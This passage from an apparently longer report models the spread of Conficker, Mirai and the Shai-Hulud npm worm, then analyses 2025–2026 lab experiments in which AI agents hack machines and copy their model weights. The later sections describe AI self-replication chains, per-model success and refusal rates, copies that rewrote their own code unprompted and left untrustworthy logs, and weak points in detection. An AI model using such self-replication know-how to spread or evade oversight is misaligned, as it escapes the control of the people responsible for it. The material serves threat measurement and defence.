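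The researchers tested whether infections disappeared as people replaced old computers. Decay rates correlated only weakly (0.26) with the decline of Windows XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than these systems, so owners of infected machines were apparently less likely than average to replace or upgrade them.

### The infections that remain

The estimate of nearly a million machines uses data only up to September 2014, and later worldwide counts of similar quality are hard to find. Interest in measuring the worm had already faded. Jisc, which runs the UK's academic network, switched off its Conficker monitoring in February 2014 because it produced only a handful of alerts a day (Jisc, 2014).

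Later figures cover only part of the population. CyberScoop (2017) reported that Trend Micro, a security company, had tallied over a million infections, but these were detections by one company's products, not a count of machines infected at one time. Hong Kong's computer emergency team recorded 565 infected addresses in the territory in the first quarter of 2019 (HKCERT, 2019). The latest dated count is for 2020. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that Trend Micro found the worm that year on hundreds of computers in industrial control systems.

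Extrapolating from 2014 gives very uncertain results. A million infected machines in 2014 would have fallen to about 4,000 by mid-2026 at the median rate of decline, or to about 46,000 at the rate of the slower countries. The worldwide rate of decline should move towards the slower rate over time, because the populations that decline quickly disappear first.

In July 2026, Carhart and Hoff reported that Conficker was still spreading in factories and other industrial sites. These sites may run the same Windows XP control computer for decades because replacing it requires a long shutdown and approval from the equipment's maker. Even when an approved patch exists, they may be able to install it only once or twice a year. Modern anti-virus software often does not run on these machines.

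Cleaning one machine at a time tends to fail in these networks because the cleaned machine is usually still vulnerable, and a contractor's laptop or USB drive can bring the worm back. Many of the networks also block connections to the internet, so their infected machines never reach a sinkhole or a telescope. Site owners often discover the worm only when they first install monitoring equipment.

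## Mirai and Shai-Hulud: worms that spread through passwords and stolen credentials

Conficker's variant B could infect a fully patched computer if a shared folder on it had a weak password. Two later worms depended on credentials for most of their growth. Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, logged in to cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords. Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, stole software developers' credentials and used them to publish copies of itself under the developers' names. Neither method needed a programming error, so patching one software flaw could not protect every vulnerable target.

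### Mirai's first day

Mirai probed random addresses for Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a device remotely. When a device answered, the worm tried ten combinations of user name and password, picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, the worm reported it to a server, and a separate program called the loader logged in and installed the worm. The operators used the infected devices as a botnet to flood websites with traffic.

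In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues followed the outbreak for seven months with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses. Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because a normally random number in each packet always matched the destination address. The telescope received them from 55.4 million addresses. Because many devices change address, the researchers instead counted the hosts scanning at the start of each hour, and this count peaked at about 600,000. They also identified the types of device with internet-wide scans and collected new versions of the worm with decoy devices called honeypots.

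On 1 August a single address scanned the internet from 01:42 to 03:59 UTC. The botnet appeared at 04:37, with 834 devices scanning in the first minute. It had infected 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours.

The researchers give a doubling time of 75 minutes (76 in a caption), which appears to be the full 20 hours divided by the 16 doublings needed to go from one device to 64,500. But after the first ten minutes, the population doubled only two and a half times in almost 20 hours, or about once every 7.8 hours. The operator had probably used the earlier scan to build a list of vulnerable devices, which the loader then infected in a burst. The 75-minute average is therefore a poor estimate of how fast Mirai spread from device to device.

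Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that growth was slow because the devices had little bandwidth, most login attempts failed, or the loader could not keep up. The first two causes fit into the formula for the compromise rate:

K = s N g / A

Here s is the scan rate, N the number of vulnerable devices, g the chance that the worm logs in to a vulnerable device it scans, and A the number of addresses it scans. Mirai skipped about 340 million addresses, so A is 3.95 billion. Most infected devices scanned at less than 250 bytes a second, or about six probes a second, though the researchers warn that this is an underestimate. If a device accepted only one of the 62 combinations, ten tries would succeed 16% of the time. With 300,000 vulnerable devices, K is then 0.26 per hour and the doubling time is 2.6 hours. The vulnerable pool was probably smaller in August, because the worm's password list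 grew over the following weeks, and a smaller pool would have slowed growth further.

Password guessing lowers K but does not change N. A device that survives ten wrong guesses is still vulnerable, and another copy of the worm can try different passwords later.

### The balance between loss and reinfection

Mirai ran only in memory, so a reboot removed it, but the device still had its factory password and another copy could infect it again. In September 2016 the population settled at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices.

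In the logistic model with a removal rate d, new infections and removals balance when the infected share of the pool is

a* = 1 − d/K

The population grows when it is below this equilibrium share and shrinks when it is above it, so a single wave of reboots has no lasting effect unless it removes every copy. To keep the population down, people have to reboot devices more often or remove devices from the pool by changing their passwords.

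In *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Griffioen (2022) measured both halves of this cycle. In early 2018, a network of 7,500 honeypots received 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses in six weeks. Each copy of Mirai generated its random numbers from a seed that included its start time. The seed was predictable enough that Griffioen could reconstruct it from the worm's probes and work out when each infection began.

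Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average, and devices that had lost the worm caught it again after an average of 33 hours. These figures give a numerical example:

- The removal rate is d = 1/12, or 0.083 per hour.
- At equilibrium an uninfected device catches the worm at the rate K a*, which equals K − d. Setting this to 1/33 gives K = 0.114 per hour.
- The equilibrium share is 1 − 0.083/0.114, or about 27%.

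This agrees with a simpler calculation, in which a device that alternates between 12 infected hours and 33 clean ones is infected 27% of the time. If the average infection lasted 10 hours instead of 12, the equilibrium share would fall to 12%. The worm would die out if the average fell below 8.8 hours. The example is only a rough description of Mirai, because the 12 hours apply to routers and the 33 hours to all devices, and individual times vary very widely around both averages.

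Griffioen counted 27,182 new infections and 26,757 removals on an average day, and 88.5% of new infections were on devices that had carried such a worm before. The basic reproduction number is the number of infections that one infected host causes in an uninfected pool, K/d in the notation used here. Griffioen reports a value of 1.0033 and concludes that Mirai could barely sustain itself. But in a steady population each infection causes one other on average, whatever K and d are, because most devices a copy could infect are already infected or no longer vulnerable. A figure close to one therefore shows only that the population was steady. In the example, K/d is 1.36.

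Almost all Mirai variants needed central loading servers to install new copies. Without those servers, their K would have dropped to zero, and reboots would have cleared the remaining infections.

### Rivals for the same devices

Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, and other operators soon released their own variants. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of control servers, with no infrastructure shared between groups. The original botnet was the largest in late September and early October, but two newer ones overtook it in mid-October. Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers that the researchers observed.

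Mirai was designed to remove competing worms. After infecting a device, it shut down the service through which it had entered and killed any rival worms it detected. Code Red II had also displaced a rival, Code Red, but partly as a side effect of the reboots it forced.

In the simplest model of such a contest, two variants share one pool and each locks the other out. If variant 2 has reached equilibrium alone, a share d₂/K₂ of the pool remains uninfected. Variant 1 can then grow only if K₁ × d₂/K₂ is larger than d₁, or equivalently, if K₁/d₁ is larger than K₂/d₂. The variant with the highest ratio of K to d should eventually hold every infected device.

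Griffioen found 39 variants. The three largest were MIORI (found on 75,249 hosts), the original Mirai (62,235) and JOSHO (23,487). Several of the model's assumptions fail, which helps explain how so many variants could coexist.

The variants had different password lists, so their pools of vulnerable devices were not identical. AKUMA had 17 login combinations that no other variant used, including one for a mobile router popular in Japan. The operator of MASUTA added the factory login of an old video recorder, and the variant grew from 810 to 3,455 hosts in one day by taking over devices in Vietnam.

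Operators also kept records of the passwords that had worked. A variant took an average of 1.5 hours to return to a device it had infected before, compared with an overall average of 33 hours. About 175,000 devices carried only one variant throughout the study, and 28,000 passed from one variant to another at least once.

The lockout was also incomplete. Mirai searched for Telnet on two ports but closed only one of them, so 8.9% of infected devices carried several variants at once. Some developers noticed the mistake and corrected it in their variants. Griffioen found no rivals on devices infected with MASUTA or SORA.

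Larger variants found free devices sooner, as the model predicts, because they had more copies scanning. The correlation between a variant's size and the time it took to take over a device was −0.50. According to the thesis, size explains half of the difference between variants, but a correlation of −0.50 explains only a quarter.

Removal rates also differed. On one provider's network, MASUTA infections lasted 32 minutes on average and MIORI infections 106 minutes. Infections by Hajime, a competing worm, lasted nine times as long as the network's average. Griffioen suspects that some variants ended their own infections early by crashing the devices.

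### Peak and decline

On 26 November 2016 some Mirai variants began to exploit a flaw in the remote management of home routers. This added a new group of devices to the pool, many of them in Europe, and the population reached its peak of about 600,000. Deutsche Telekom, whose customers used many of the affected routers, soon distributed a patch through its automatic update system. By 10 December the European networks that had risen in the rankings had fallen back. The devices that Mirai reached through a software flaw therefore left the pool within about two weeks, while those with factory passwords remained.

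By late February 2017 the population had fallen to about 100,000. Three networks accounted for 30% of the total fall, and one of them, Telefónica Colombia, lost 98.5% of its infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues infer that some network operators had taken action. That is consistent with *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019), which reports that more than 87% of infected devices of this kind were on broadband networks, where consumers and their internet providers have to deal with them.

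*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?*, by Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, found that Mirai's descendants were still among the dominant worms on IoT devices in network telescope data up to May 2020. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, published nearly ten years after Mirai's source code appeared, describes factory passwords as a weakness that attackers still exploit widely.

### How Shai-Hulud copies itself

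Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a registry from which programmers download packages of reusable JavaScript code. Most software projects rely on many packages written by other people. To publish a new version of a package, a developer's computer sends the registry a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password.

Microsoft describes the cycle in its analysis of an August 2026 version of the worm. A developer installs an infected package, and npm automatically runs a script in the package that starts the worm. The worm searches the computer for tokens and other credentials. If it finds a token that can publish to npm, it downloads every package the token controls, adds itself to each one and publishes the results as minor updates. Other people then install those updates.

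The hosts in this outbreak are developer accounts, packages, and the machines the worm runs on. The worm does not need to scan for them, because each stolen token leads to the packages it can publish. An account is vulnerable if its owner installs other people's packages on a machine that also stores a working publishing credential. Both practices are normal in software development. NCSC NZ's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) explains that the worm logs in to the registry as the compromised developer, so a malicious release arrives through the same channel as a genuine one.

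### Waves from September 2025 to October 2026

The first wave of Shai-Hulud lasted from 15 to 18 September 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), and the coordination centre CERT/CC both reported over 500 compromised packages. A news report quoted in Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. The official figure therefore probably counts versions, since the worm could publish several versions of one package.

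A second wave began on 21 November. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the security company Datadog counted 796 infected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. The worm uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories (online folders for code). Another security company, Wiz, found 400,000 secrets in about 30,000 of these repositories, according to Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025).

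Successors appeared in 2026, many of them called Mini Shai-Hulud. The largest by these counts was ChainDrop, in early August. Microsoft identified more than 400 infected packages from unrelated publishers. The security company Aikido counted three times as many, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, are the packages' usual total. Far fewer people would have installed the infected versions, which were available only briefly.

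Three smaller cases were reported in the following ten weeks. *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Socket, 2026) describes an attack on a single package. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of the worm returned after 111 days. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) covers the latest case.

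| Date | Wave or case | Extent | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 September 2025 | First wave | 195 packages, over 500 versions | News report quoted by Briefly |
| 21–24 November 2025 | Second wave | 796 packages | Datadog (vendor) |
| Early August 2026 | ChainDrop | Over 400 packages | Microsoft (vendor) |
| Early August 2026 | ChainDrop | Over 1,300 packages | Aikido (vendor) |
| 28 August 2026 | OpenAPI React Query Codegen | 10 versions of one package | Socket (vendor) |
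| Early September 2026 | Return of a known version | 4 package releases | Aikido (vendor) |
| 8 October 2026 | Tensorlake | 1 version of one package | Cross (news report) |

### How fast it spread

These counts are totals for each wave, so they do not give a growth rate. Trent (2026), in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, writes that one stolen account can lead to hundreds of infected packages within hours, but this is a description, not a measurement.

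If the second wave started from one package and reached 796 in four days, it doubled every ten hours on average. As with Mirai's 75 minutes, the actual growth could have been very uneven. One token may give access to a single package or a hundred, so the number of infected packages rises in jumps. The attackers may also have started with several stolen accounts.

In the same wave, there were about 38 repositories of stolen data for every infected package. If each repository came from a different machine, the worm spread to about one new package for every 38 machines it infected, so most of those machines probably held no publishing token it could use. The ratio is uncertain because one machine could create several repositories, and others may have created none.

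### Removal by a central registry

Code Red and Conficker declined only as fast as thousands or millions of separate owners acted. On npm, one organisation can delete an infected release for everybody. The removal rate is close to zero until someone recognises the release as malicious, and then it can rise to nearly 100% within minutes or hours. It therefore depends on how quickly people detect the worm and hardly at all on the number of owners.

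At the second wave's ratio, an infected package has to reach about 38 machines before its removal to produce one more infected package on average. To keep the outbreak from sustaining itself, the registry would have to remove a package within 3.8 hours if it infects ten machines an hour, or within 23 minutes if it is popular and infects 100 an hour.

A registry or code platform can also shrink the vulnerable pool by revoking credentials, because an account with no valid token can no longer publish the worm. Deleting a package without revoking the token is like rebooting a Mirai device without changing its password. According to Wiz figures reported by Xcitium, over 60% of the npm tokens stolen in the second wave were still valid in early December 2025. Whoever held them could have started another outbreak.

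GitHub, which owns npm, removed the malicious packages in the first wave and moved to block further uploads. In October 2025 npm limited the lifetime of new publishing tokens to 90 days, and in November it stopped issuing an older type of token, but the second wave still followed. In December, GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) announced further measures, including staged publishing, which adds a review period before a new release goes live. Staged publishing arrived five months later.

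GitHub describes the later changes in *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. They affect different parts of the worm's cycle:

| Change | Date in 2026 | Likely effect on an outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Important npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after a change of e-mail address or use of a recovery code | June | Makes it harder to steal a first account |
| With staged publishing, a person must approve each release using a second login factor | May | Lowers K, because a stolen token alone cannot publish |
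| Version 12 of the npm program stops running install scripts unless the user allows them | Announced in June | Lowers K, because installing a package no longer starts the worm |
| Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates, waits until a release is three days old | July | Lowers K and gives the registry time to remove the release |
| Business users can revoke all their GitHub credentials at once | June | Shrinks the pool and speeds up removal |

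The three-day wait protects users from a malicious release only if someone notices it and the registry deletes it before the wait ends. Dependabot still proposes security updates immediately.

ChainDrop spread after most of these changes, but this does not show that they failed, because staged publishing is optional and users had to install the new version of npm to get its protection. Microsoft found that the worm checked whether each stolen token could bypass the second login factor, so it looked for accounts without that protection. Nobody has published a comparison of infection rates with and without the new measures.

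### Copies and credentials outside the registry

Infected releases can remain in company caches and on build servers after npm has deleted them. Microsoft also found that ChainDrop could use stolen GitHub credentials to add files to a developer's repositories. These files restart the worm when someone opens the project in certain programming tools, including Claude and Visual Studio Code. The worm can therefore also spread between developers without going through npm.

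Companies can also reinfect themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the incident response firm Sygnia has worked with victims that used their own infected packages internally. When such a company rebuilds a computer and reinstalls its usual software, the worm can return. As with Mirai, a cleaned machine is immediately vulnerable again, but here the source of reinfection is inside the company.

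Some versions make removal dangerous. The Tensorlake release installed a program that deletes the user's home directory if someone revokes the stolen GitHub token. Cross points out that the standard response, revoking credentials first and cleaning up afterwards, would destroy data. Owners have to disable the program before they revoke the token, and the thief can keep using the token in the meantime. ChainDrop could install a similar component under certain conditions. The second wave in 2025 could instead destroy the user's files if it failed both to spread and to send out stolen data.

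Replacing stored tokens with short-lived credentials removes one target but not all of them. Under npm's trusted publishing, an automated build process proves its identity to the registry each time it publishes, so there is no permanent token to steal. But ChainDrop could publish from inside a running build process. The registry then attached valid provenance, a signed record of where a release came from, because the release had come from the developer's own system. All ten malicious versions in the case Socket describes had valid provenance.

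Woollacott reports that the version that returned in September 2026 got past npm's malware scanning, even though researchers had documented it months earlier. A month later, npm removed the infected Tensorlake release within about a day.

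## AI-driven worms in laboratory networks, 2025 and 2026

The worms described so far spread by methods fixed in advance. An AI-driven worm instead uses a language model to examine each new machine and work out how to get in. In 2025 researchers mostly tested the separate skills such a worm needs. In 2026 several groups tested the whole process, and two experiments are detailed enough to treat as records of a growing population.

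### What an AI worm copies

A language model runs from a large file of numbers called weights, which its developer produces by training. Running a capable model at a useful speed usually takes a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once. An agent combines a model with a program, often called a harness, that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to the model. People use "AI worm" for at least three things, which copy different parts of this system.

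A self-copying prompt is text that gets an AI assistant to copy it into the messages the assistant sends, so that other assistants read it and do the same. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) cites RAGworm, a demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi that spread between AI e-mail assistants. These assistants look up stored messages before they write a new one, and can copy the prompt from a stored message into the reply. Growth would depend on how often assistants retrieve the infected message and how many people they write to. A self-copying prompt is not an AI-driven worm in the sense used here, because it does not use the model to choose how to spread.

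An agent can copy only its harness to a new machine. The copy is small and runs on almost any computer, but it has to send its prompts to a model elsewhere and stops working if it loses that connection.

An agent can also copy the model's weights to each new machine. The machine can then run the model independently, but it needs enough memory and processing power to do so, which greatly reduces the number of machines that can host the worm.

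### The Toronto experiment

Guan's group, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released a worm into a closed network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one. The network imitated a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices. Every machine had at least one security weakness, none ran defensive software, and each could reach all the others. The worm used a freely downloadable AI model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting from one attacking machine and letting the worm run unattended for seven days.

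| Stage reached within seven days | Machines (average of 15 runs) | Share of the network |
|---|---|---|
| The worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| The worm gained administrator rights | 23.1 | 70% |
| A new copy of the worm was running | 20.4 | 61.8% |

The paper gives the share in the middle row as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 machines are 70% of the network's 33. The 73.8% is their share of the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had identified.

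The longest line of descent in each run averaged 5.1 generations, and two runs reached seven. The number of infected machines varied between runs, with a spread of about 3 either side of the average.

The researchers could inspect every machine, so they avoided the problems of network telescopes and sinkholes. However, they could not trust the worm's logs, because copies sometimes rewrote their own code after a failed attempt without being instructed to. The researchers therefore probed each machine separately and counted it only if the probe and the log agreed.

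The worm took control of a machine in 44% of its attempts, and it started a new copy after 88% of those successes. At those rates, it needed about 2.6 attempts for each new copy. Most failures came from errors in the code that the model wrote rather than from a poor choice of approach. The worm could usually try again after a failed attempt, as Mirai could after a wrong password guess, but some attempts damaged the target's software too badly for another attack.

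Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. With access to published descriptions of these flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Code Red used one flaw, so patching it removed a machine from the vulnerable pool. The Toronto worm's pool includes any machine with a weakness that the model can find and use, and the pool grows whenever somebody publishes a new weakness.

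The Toronto network was far more favourable to a worm than the internet is. Code Red had to try about 12,000 addresses on average to hit a vulnerable server, because there were only 360,000 of them among 4.3 billion addresses. In the Toronto network every machine was vulnerable, and nobody patched, cleaned or disconnected anything during the seven days. Guan and colleagues say they tested how well the worm attacks a given machine, not whether it can find rare targets or escape active defenders.

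### Why growth was not exponential

Averaged over the 15 runs, the number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line and then more slowly. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, averaging a little over seven hours per new machine.

A logistic curve that starts with one infected machine out of 33 and reaches half of them on day five has a doubling time of one day. After two and a half days it reaches only 5 machines, while linear growth would give at least 8. On day seven it reaches 26, while the measured average was 20.4. The worm therefore started faster and finished more slowly than the logistic model predicts.

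Guan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the limited size of the network and to the remaining machines being hard to infect. The experiment's design suggests several reasons for the straight line before the slowdown, but these are inferences.

The network was too small for exponential growth to last. If every copy had made two more, five generations would have needed 62 machines, so even a perfect worm would have run out of targets in as many generations as the real one reached.

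Copies also reserved their targets so that no two attacked the same machine. This avoided some of the attempts that a scanning worm wastes on infected machines. But once more than half the network is infected, copies outnumber uninfected machines, and some have nothing to attack. Reservations can help explain the late slowdown, but they should hardly have mattered in the first days, when uninfected machines far outnumbered copies.

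The copies shared a limited supply of computing as well. Each run could send about ten requests to the model at once. If each copy makes one request at a time, copies beyond roughly the tenth only lengthen the queue. The worm's total request rate is then fixed, and so is the rate at which it captures machines, because each target takes hundreds of requests. Slammer's total scan rate levelled off for a similar reason once its copies had filled the available bandwidth. The limit in Toronto may have been somewhat above ten copies, since each copy also spends time running commands and waiting for results.

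Differences between the machines might explain why growth was already linear with only a few copies, which neither reservations nor the queue can explain. The worm captures the easiest machines first, so the remaining ones are harder on average as the number of attackers rises, and the two effects partly cancel.

Averaging may also have straightened the curve. With so few machines, an early success or failure can shift a whole run by a day or more, and the average of runs that start spreading quickly at different times rises more gradually than any single run. Giving every copy its own processor, or repeating the experiment in a network of several hundred machines, would show how much each of these causes contributed.

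### How the shared processors affected the timings

The researchers had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they pooled the GPUs. Twenty of them could each handle about six requests at once, and the ten older ones about three. The pool could therefore handle about 150 requests at once, or about ten for each run.

Every run had this capacity from the first minute. Guan and colleagues compare it to a worm that has already captured a few machines with GPUs, and warn that an attacker starting with only one such machine could progress more slowly. A worm with one of the older GPUs would have had room for three requests instead of ten. An outbreak that starts from nothing would therefore probably take longer than the five days measured.

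Later in a run, the pool may have had the opposite effect. Five of the 33 machines stood in for GPU servers but had no real GPUs, so capturing them added no computing power. Five real GPUs would have added room for 15 to 30 requests. A worm that captured them early could eventually have grown faster than the one in the experiment.

The main runs also did not require the worm to install its model anywhere. In a separate test of this step, the researchers gave the worm administrator access to each machine at the start. The worm set up a working model and launched a copy of itself that used the model in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). It succeeded in copying just its program in 30 of the same 32. The difference came largely from having to install and configure the software that runs a model.

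In the main runs, each copy sent its queries to the model through its parent, and so on up to the first machine, the only one that contacted the pool. Switching off that machine would probably have cut every copy off from the model. The paper describes a worm with no single point of failure, whose copies can switch between captured GPUs, but the runs that produced the growth curve did not test that ability.

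### Copying the model itself

One month earlier, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had reported tests of agents that also copy the model weights. The paper came from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities of AI systems.

Each agent had to break into a second machine, copy a model and harness to it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success if the new model answered questions. Alibaba's openly available Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied the largest Qwen model. A population started by a Claude or GPT agent would consist of Qwen copies after the first generation.

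Some agents refused the task. Air and colleagues exclude refusals from their success rates, which is reasonable for measuring ability. The success rate across all runs, including refusals, is closer to what would happen if somebody gave the instruction once.

| Model | Successes, out of runs without a refusal | Success rate | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
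| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

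The best rate rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released nine months later. Each sample had only 36 runs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an outside commentator singled out this increase as the new finding in the study.

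Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4 almost entirely because it was much better at moving a large file and setting up the software. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only 8 and got a model to answer in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and got an answer in 29. The targets were so easy to break into that these runs could not have shown any improvement at that step.

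The comparison between the Qwen models is less certain. The 27-billion-parameter model did better than the 122-billion-parameter model, with 16 of 48 against 9 of 47, but the difference could be due to chance, and the two ran in different harnesses. The result does show that a model small enough to run on a single GPU can complete the task.

### Three copies in 2 hours 41 minutes

To spread beyond one machine, a copy must be able to copy itself. Air and colleagues tested this by starting a new run from a successful copy made by Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, then another from a copy made by the second generation. The success rate was 19% in the first generation, 9% in the second and 6% in the third, again without refusals.

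The worm gained full control in 64% of first-generation runs, and in 94% and 96% of runs in the two later generations. But of the runs that gained control, the share that produced a working copy fell from 30% to 9% and then 7%. One possible reason is that each copy has to work with the installation its parent left behind, so small faults build up. The researchers concluded that copies mostly kept their abilities. Each generation attacked a different target, which could also explain the fall, and the figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

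A worm population grows only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average. To do that, a copy has to attack more than three machines at a 33% success rate, more than five at 19%, and about sixteen at 6%. The experiments gave each agent one target, so they do not show whether a copy could keep going long enough to attack that many.

One experiment used rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene again. The agent copied itself to the American machine, that copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per generation. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

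Each machine made only one copy, so this was a chain rather than a growing population. If every machine had kept making copies at a rate of one per 54 minutes, the population would have doubled in that time, about half as fast as Code Red. If only one attempt in three succeeded and failures took as long as successes, it would have doubled about every 2.2 hours. Both figures exclude the time needed to find the next machine.

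The researchers gave the agent the name of its target, so it did not have to find one. A setting on each machine in the chain made the same name lead to the next machine. Every target had a single, simple weakness and a suitable GPU, and none had the defences of a normal company server. Each one stored login details for the underlying machine in a place where a real web application rarely keeps them. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle in practice, but they did not test this.

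The chain therefore shows how long an attack took to produce a working copy, but not how fast machines would be compromised on the internet, because that also depends on the search for targets. Searching made up nearly all of Slammer's activity, while the Palisade agents did no searching and took most of an hour to infect a machine.

### 119 gigabytes against 404 bytes

The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest model that copied itself in the Palisade tests, take up about 119 gigabytes. That is about 295 million times the size of a Slammer packet, which was 404 bytes.

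| Speed of the connection | Time to send one Slammer packet | Time to send 119 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 3 microseconds | 16 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 32 microseconds | 2.6 hours |
| 20 megabits per second | 160 microseconds | 13 hours |

At 1 gigabit per second, a host could send at most 3.8 copies an hour, even if every other step took no time. This is more than Code Red's compromise rate of 1.6 per hour, so file size alone would not make a weight-copying worm slower than Code Red on a fast connection, but it would on an ordinary home connection.

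The chain of three copies used the smaller 27-billion-parameter model. Models commonly use one or two bytes per parameter, so its weights would be 27 to 54 gigabytes and would take 4 to 7 minutes to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. If the rented machines had connections that fast, most of the 54 minutes went to breaking in and setting up the model.

In some runs, the agent found the model on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and had the new machine download the weights from there instead of sending them itself. The parent then sends very little, so its connection no longer limits how many copies it can make. But the worm now relies on a central source, which could block the downloads, much as npm can delete an infected package.

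Air and colleagues list large network transfers, new model servers and unusual GPU activity as signs that could reveal such a worm, but they note that companies working with AI move large models every day. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. They cite a median of 10 days before a company detects an intrusion, which is longer than an entire run of the Toronto experiment.

### Earlier tests of replication

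Before these experiments, researchers usually tested each step of self-replication separately. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining money or computing power, getting a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and keeping it running there. The five models they tested succeeded at many of the steps but posed no credible threat of replicating by themselves at the time.

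The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in a post about the benchmark that models did well at obtaining computing power and poorly at installing themselves on it and keeping access. Opus 4 had the same difficulty in the Palisade tests. AISI also cautions that a model could complete every part separately and still fail at the whole process.

Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of ten tries succeeded. A model that succeeds in 7% of its tries would solve a task 52% of the time by this measure, so the scores are not comparable with the single-run success rates in the Palisade tests.

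Air and colleagues also cite two higher figures. In a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, an agent with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts. The researchers had given the agent access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in. Success in the UK institute's own replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its trend report. The institute did not observe any model trying to replicate without being instructed to.

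Only comparisons within one test, such as the one between Claude models, measure progress over time. The later agents had a harder task, so putting these percentages on one curve would misleadingly suggest that ability fell from 70% in 2025 to 33% for the best Qwen model in 2026.

### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

Machines with a large GPU are scarce and usually belong to organisations that look after them. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a study of whether a worm could instead use cheap connected devices, which are plentiful and often insecure. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, conclude that small models may be months away from being able to spread across such devices.

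The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. According to a Chinese report, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, people, not an AI, had divided up and installed this model. In a separate test, a 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

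The closest thing to a worm was a test on eight emulated Android devices behind a firewall. An agent using GLM-5.2, a larger open model, had to spread a separate 8-billion-parameter model from device to device. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and 量子位 adds that it reached seven in the other. Because GLM-5.2 directed the spread, the result does not show that a model small enough to run on such devices could direct its own. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them.

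The researchers had also made the devices easy to break into by having them accept commands without a password. As Saxton notes, Anthropic's researchers describe the result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps.

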